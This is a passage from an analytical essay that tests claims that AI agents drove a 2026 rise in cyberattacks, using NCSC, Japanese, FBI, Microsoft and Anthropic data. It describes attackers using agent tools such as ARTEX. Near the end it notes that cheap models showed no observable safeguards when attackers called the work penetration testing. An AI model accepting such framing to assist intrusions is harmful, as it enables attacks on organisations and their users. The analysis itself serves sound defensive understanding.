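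The PaperCut attacker, who used agents to take control of some networks within minutes, probably had far more victims than any of these. But this part of Arora's essay concerns how many people are behind a campaign, which can't be determined from a high number of victims.

### How much AI helps beginners

AI makes less of a change when it saves an expert time than when it lets beginners do something they couldn't do before. Arora's statement about a single attacker covers both cases, but his statement about a weapon for anyone with a credit card and a computer depends much more on the second.

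Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. It matched the owners' actions to the ATT&CK catalogue and recorded 13,873 of them, about 17 per account. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, says Anthropic found evidence consistent with AI helping low-skilled attackers do things that would previously have been beyond them.

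A study like this can't support a much stronger claim than "consistent with". Anthropic could see that an account's owner asked for something advanced, but it had no comparable group of beginners working without AI. Some owners may have been experts who asked simple questions to save time. The 832 accounts were also the ones with enough detail to analyse, so they probably include a larger share of busy and ambitious users than the other banned accounts.

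A controlled experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to work with or without an AI model, give them all the same practice network to break into, and compare how far they got. In 2024 Meta tried something similar with 62 of its employees, half of them novices. Each attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet and a similar one with the internet and Llama 3 405B, Meta's best model at the time. The model made no statistically significant difference.

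That result is now a poor guide to what beginners can do, because the agents of 2026 can carry out the attack rather than just answer questions, as Llama 3 did. A more relevant experiment today would be to give beginners an agent and test whether they could choose a suitable target, notice when the agent had gone wrong and do something useful with what it found. If Walton was right about JADEPUFFER's owner, they would have failed the last part.

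Sherrod DeGrippo, who leads threat intelligence at Unit 42, expects the largest change among people who previously posed little threat. According to News Anyway, she warned that someone with a grudge against a former employer would now have the tools to act on it. This is plausible, because such a person may only want to cause damage and would not need to collect a ransom. But this was a prediction, and she did not give an example.

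### Which attackers get caught

Investigators choose which cases to publish, and they tend to choose unusual ones. Anthropic said that its cases were not typical misuse. Ten published campaigns could come from a total of 20 or 20,000, so published cases can show that something is possible but not how common it is.

These cases also mostly involve attackers who made mistakes. Google found exploit_agent because someone left a server open, and the French-speaking app searcher described by Anthropic had exposed the address of one of their own machines. Using agents makes such discoveries more likely. According to Help Net Security, Google judged that current attack frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. A careful attacker who used AI for a single difficult step might leave no sign of it.

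Mishcon de Reya pointed out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that the most capable attackers may use open-source models to avoid being watched. The known cases could therefore understate what skilled attackers are doing with AI and overstate how much ordinary cybercrime depends on it.

Organisations that see a wider range of attacks describe a more gradual change. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft found that in most of the campaigns it observed in the year to June, people still chose the targets, made the decisions and carried out the most complex intrusions. Even Anthropic found that a person had directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

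DeGrippo took a similar view at the August briefing where her colleague described the ten-hour ransom attack. Kapko reported her as saying that attackers were using AI at every stage and that attacks in which agents did everything at once were not far off, "but right now it's piece by piece by piece". The ransom attack, in which agents handled one stage after another while a person made the main decisions, was still an exception among the attacks her team saw.

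## Attack statistics: did attacks increase, and was AI the cause?

Attacks increased in the autumn of 2026, most clearly in Japan, and AI tools were very likely part of the reason. The evidence for Arora's six-month window is more mixed. Japanese companies reported hacking breaches at twice the previous year's rate between April and September, but Britain's count of serious incidents for the year to August fell. None of these figures separates attacks that used AI from the rest, so AI's share of any increase is a matter of judgement.

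### Britain before and after September

Britain's NCSC counts the attacks that organisations report to it, the incidents that need its support, and the ones it considers nationally significant. Its year ends on 31 August, so the latest figures cover the first five months of the period under review. Those figures appear in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, and the earlier ones in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike* and TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns*.

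| Year to 31 August | Reports of attacks | Incidents needing support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6% in the latest year but stayed below their level of two years earlier. Incidents needing support fell by 21%, and nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. If attacks had run at twice their usual rate from April to August, after seven ordinary months, reports for the year would have risen by about 42%.

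Better detection should also have increased the number of reports. Enrolment in the NCSC's Early Warning service, which tells organisations when they may have been hacked, rose by 52%, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. But many victims never report an attack, and the NCSC may have become stricter about which incidents need its help, so small attacks could have multiplied without much effect on the table, though a large rise in serious ones would be hard to miss.

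The NCSC's account changed in the autumn. On 24 November it published a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attackers using AI agents designed for penetration testing. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Compared with people working without them, the agents were faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from their failures and cost little to run.

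The NCSC did not think the attacks were novel. None of the weaknesses was new, and a typical attacker could already get the tools the agents used. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the agents mostly looked for default or leaked passwords, careless cloud settings and weak points in the interfaces through which programs exchange data, rather than using known software vulnerabilities. This is very close to what Arora described in March.

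AI-assisted attacks can rise markedly without an increase in total attacks. Suppose attackers carried out 1,000 attacks in August, 50 of them with AI agents, and 1,000 in October, 300 of them with AI agents. AI-assisted attacks would have increased sixfold, but the total would be unchanged because some attackers had only switched tools. The NCSC gave no figures for AI-assisted attacks or total attacks.

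On 3 November, three weeks before the blog post, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was still warning of a general increase to come. He saw "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reported. The AI-assisted attacks his staff had seen since September may not yet have made much difference to the total, or the agency may have become more certain during November.

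### Japan's October

Japan has actual counts for the autumn. Companies there must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovery. *Double Trouble*, a Nippon.com article, gives the commission's preliminary figures for leaks caused by unauthorised access, and *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص*, an Egyptian news report from El Balad, adds some monthly totals.

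| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| May 2026 | 163 | 5.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| April to September 2026 | 1,264 | 6.9 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The commission counted 2,094 reports from April to 16 October, 830 of them in October, which leaves 1,264 for April to September. Those six months match Arora's window almost exactly and had slightly more reports than the whole previous year. The daily rate then rose fivefold between September and October, just after the window closed.

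The October jump probably exaggerates the increase in attacks, because one break-in at a cloud provider can expose many customers' data, and each customer then has to report it. If 300 online shops use the same supplier, one break-in could add 300 reports to the count. Estore, which helps other companies run online shops, announced a breach affecting about 23 million people, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nhật Bản báo động làn sóng rò rỉ dữ liệu*, a Vietnamese news report.

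A separate count by MM Research Institute, a Tokyo market research firm, supports this explanation. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies*, also on Nippon.com, gives the institute's totals as 454 leaks from January to September and 485 by 13 October. That is 31 leaks in the first 13 days of October, or about 2.4 a day, up about 43% from 1.7 a day earlier in the year. This increase is far smaller than the commission's fivefold jump.

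The two counts also differ on the largest leaks. The firm found 19 leaks of at least a million records between January and mid-October. The commission received 22 reports of leaks affecting more than a million people in the first 16 days of October. Several companies may have reported the same breach, or the firm may have missed breaches that companies had reported to the commission but not yet announced.

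Even by the lower count, there were 454 leaks up to September, 49% more than in the same months of 2025, although three of the 2026 months came before Arora's essay. Leaks at companies with 300 or fewer employees nearly doubled, while those at companies with more than 1,000 rose by a third. Murphy and Stone had predicted roughly this pattern in 2025.

The evidence that AI was responsible is weaker. *Double Trouble* mentions a belief that AI tools helped in many of the breaches, but gives no number. According to An ninh Thủ đô, Tetsutaro Uehara, a security specialist at Ritsumeikan University, thought attackers were taking large amounts of data through flaws in public websites and online services instead of working quietly into internal networks. AI agents are well suited to such attacks, but people with ordinary scanning software can carry them out too.

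Comparisons of Japanese figures also depend on what the figures include. Total reported leaks of personal data fell from 21,007 to 19,417 in the year to March 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*. Many of those were mistakes, such as a pharmacy giving documents to the wrong person. Hacking made up less than a tenth of the total, so it could double without reversing the fall.

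### American warnings without totals

The FBI has issued two main warnings. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes the 13 November alert about ARTEX, free penetration testing software that the NCSC also considered the most prominent of its kind. The FBI dated the first known attacks using ARTEX to August and said the software let people with very little technical expertise attack several targets at once.

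On 5 December, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world "since at least October 2026", according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The victims included government and law enforcement bodies, which the FBI did not name. The two warnings probably cover different attacks, since the first warning dates AI-assisted attacks to August. Both warnings give the date of the earliest known attack, which cannot show a rise without a figure for the months before.

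*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the FBI also listed 102 internet addresses connected with the activity. Companies can search their logs for these addresses, but the number is little evidence of scale because one attacker can use dozens. The FBI would have had to compare automated attacks with all others to show that attacks in general had become largely automated. CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

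Researchers have counted the tools more precisely than the attacks. In early November they found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Infrawatch, a security intelligence company, found 8,105 machines running ARTEX or similar software. Some of these belong to legitimate testers, and one person can run several. Attackers who hide their equipment properly would not appear in either count.

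News coverage may have made the autumn look worse than it was. Widespread technology failures affected Microsoft's services and several American agencies in the weeks before the December warning. Skinner noted that officials attributed most of them to technical problems, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident.

### More vulnerabilities and more zero-days

Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025, according to Help Net Security. August falls within Arora's window. If zero-days appeared independently at the 2025 rate, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 30,000 months, so the increase was almost certainly more than ordinary variation. The true odds are less extreme, because attackers often use several zero-days together and August was a peak.

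A zero-day is added to such a count when somebody discovers that attackers are using it. Better detection can therefore raise the number, and attackers may have been using some of August's zero-days for months. The count also treats a flaw used against one embassy the same as a flaw used against 10,000 companies, and it doesn't show whether the attackers found the flaw with AI.

Google also found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities and the number of exploits for them both nearly doubled between January and August. If so, attackers were exploiting about the same share of a much larger number of vulnerabilities. Defenders found some of these by scanning their own products, as Palo Alto Networks did in the spring. Patches can also help attackers by revealing the flaws they fix, so the rise in exploits may partly be a side effect of better defence.

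Defenders' scanning explains the zero-days less well, since attackers had them before any patch existed. In April, Palo Alto Networks predicted that attackers would discover zero-days at scale, and the August figure fits that forecast. Neither has much to do with the attacks that the NCSC saw from September, which relied on old weaknesses.

Microsoft expects a record of about 72,000 CVEs (publicly listed software vulnerabilities) in 2026, or about 200 a day. Its annual report covers July 2025 to June 2026, so only the last three full months come after Arora's March warning. Attackers got in by exploiting internet-facing applications in 24% of the intrusions Microsoft's incident responders investigated, up from 15% a year earlier, Help Net Security reported. The share that began with phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to get passwords or install malware, rose from 7% to 23%.

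These are shares of Microsoft's own cases, so a share can rise even when the number of attacks falls. If its staff investigated 1,000 intrusions in the first year and 600 in the second, exploits against such applications would have fallen from 150 to 144 while their share rose from 15% to 24%. The shares do show that how attackers got in changed. Phishing's share grew more than that of exploits, but Arora's essay was mainly about weaknesses in software and its settings, so his warning mostly doesn't cover the growth in phishing.

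Microsoft saw intrusions run by AI in that period, but at "low volumes". The NCSC concluded that none of the AI use it saw in real attacks in its year to August had made a new class of attack possible, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*.

### Money lost

The main loss figures are little help in judging whether attacks increased after Arora's March 2026 warning because they only run through 2025. Americans reported losing more than $20 billion to cybercrime that year, up from $16.4 billion in 2024, according to FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025*. AI scams accounted for nearly $893 million, MeriTalk reported, which is less than 5% of the total. Many of these scams used fake profiles or convincing videos of public figures and did not require breaking into any system.

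The FBI also received more than 3,600 complaints about ransomware in 2025, with reported losses of just over $32 million. That averages about $9,000 per complaint, which is so low that many victims must have left out some or all of their losses. A rise in reported losses for 2026 could therefore mean that attackers took more money or that victims reported more of what they lost.

New Zealand's reported cyber losses vary so much that a single quarter's change can mislead. They fell from NZ$12.4 million in the third quarter of 2025 to NZ$3.2 million in the fourth, according to the country's NCSC. The agency's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* reports that they then rose 76% to NZ$5.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. That was still less than half the figure from six months before. The number of incidents hardly changed, going from 1,131 to 1,164. The quarter ended the day after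 Arora published his essay, so AI models released later cannot explain the rise in losses.

### Attempts and successes

AI agents make attacks easier to attempt, so attempts should increase faster than successful attacks. If an attacker makes ten times as many attempts but succeeds in one out of 400 instead of one out of 100, the number of victims rises 2.5 times. Company security staff would see a tenfold increase in attempts and might reasonably call it unprecedented, while a regulator who counts only breaches would see a 2.5-fold increase.

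The British statement describes automated attempts to find and exploit weaknesses in internet-connected services, and says that some services became unavailable and some systems were breached, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. An outage does not always mean that an attack succeeded in the usual sense, because an agent looking for a way in can overload a website with requests without the attacker getting any data.

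The NCSC thought good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also called the agents noisy, meaning easy to detect, though later versions may be quieter. David Liebenberg of Cisco Talos, a threat research group, said that less sophisticated attacks can have a large psychological effect even when defenders stop them quickly, according to Combs (2026), *FBI working with private sector and US allies*.

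Japan's figures are the best evidence that successful attacks increased too, because a company files a report only after it finds that someone may have accessed personal data. Reports of very large leaks increased at least as fast as reports of small ones. According to El Balad, companies filed five reports of leaks affecting more than a million people in September and 22 in the first half of October. More diligent reporting of minor incidents would not explain that pattern, though a few breaches at large suppliers could.

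### Whether AI was the cause

Investigators usually infer the use of AI from traces, and they have become better at recognising them. Suppose that in August they spotted AI in one out of ten attacks that used it, and by November in four out of ten, because they had learned to recognise the traces ARTEX leaves. The number of known AI-assisted attacks would quadruple even if attackers had changed nothing. Better detection could explain some of the autumn rise in Britain, especially as the agents are noisy and the agencies were looking for them.

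It is also possible to underestimate AI's role. Anthropic pointed out that the ATT&CK catalogue does not yet cover an agent's autonomous decisions, so a record based on it can list the same techniques whether a person or an agent chose them.

Each company also sees a different group of attackers. In Microsoft's cases, phishing more than tripled as a share of intrusions. Among accounts Anthropic banned, the use of AI to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6%, according to Mishcon de Reya. Both could be true if attackers wrote their messages with other companies' models or without AI. But neither company's data is a representative sample of all attacks, and combining them would not make it one.

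War is another plausible cause. Combs reported that Iran-backed attacks on the United States had risen sharply since the American and Israeli attack on Iran at the end of February, a month before Arora's essay. In Britain, hostile states were behind about three quarters of the more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure*. A rise caused by these conflicts would probably have begun in the spring and mainly affected governments and infrastructure, so it would not easily explain a surge of leaks at small Japanese companies in October.

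The timing fits cheap AI agents better than the kind of model Arora warned about. Developers put models of that kind on general sale between late April and July, but British reports of attacks had barely risen by the end of August. The first known ARTEX attacks came in August, the British rise began in September, and the steepest Japanese rise began in October. The FBI examined attackers' copies of ARTEX and found that they mostly used DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which showed no observable safeguards when the attacker described the work as penetration testing.

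This supports Arora's claim that sophisticated attacks would become easier, and his emphasis on neglected weaknesses. It gives less support to his focus on the coming models from Anthropic and OpenAI, since attackers seem to have done most of this work with free software and weaker models. The timing is only weak evidence of cause, because there were so many possible causes that year that at least one was bound to come shortly before any increase.

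The developer of ARTEX removed its code from public view on 8 October after reports of abuse, but the software stayed in use. Other people had already copied it, a commercial version was in circulation, and Amazon's decoy systems were still recording ARTEX agents on 5 November. The change in attack numbers over the weeks after the removal is therefore not a good test of whether ARTEX was driving attacks.
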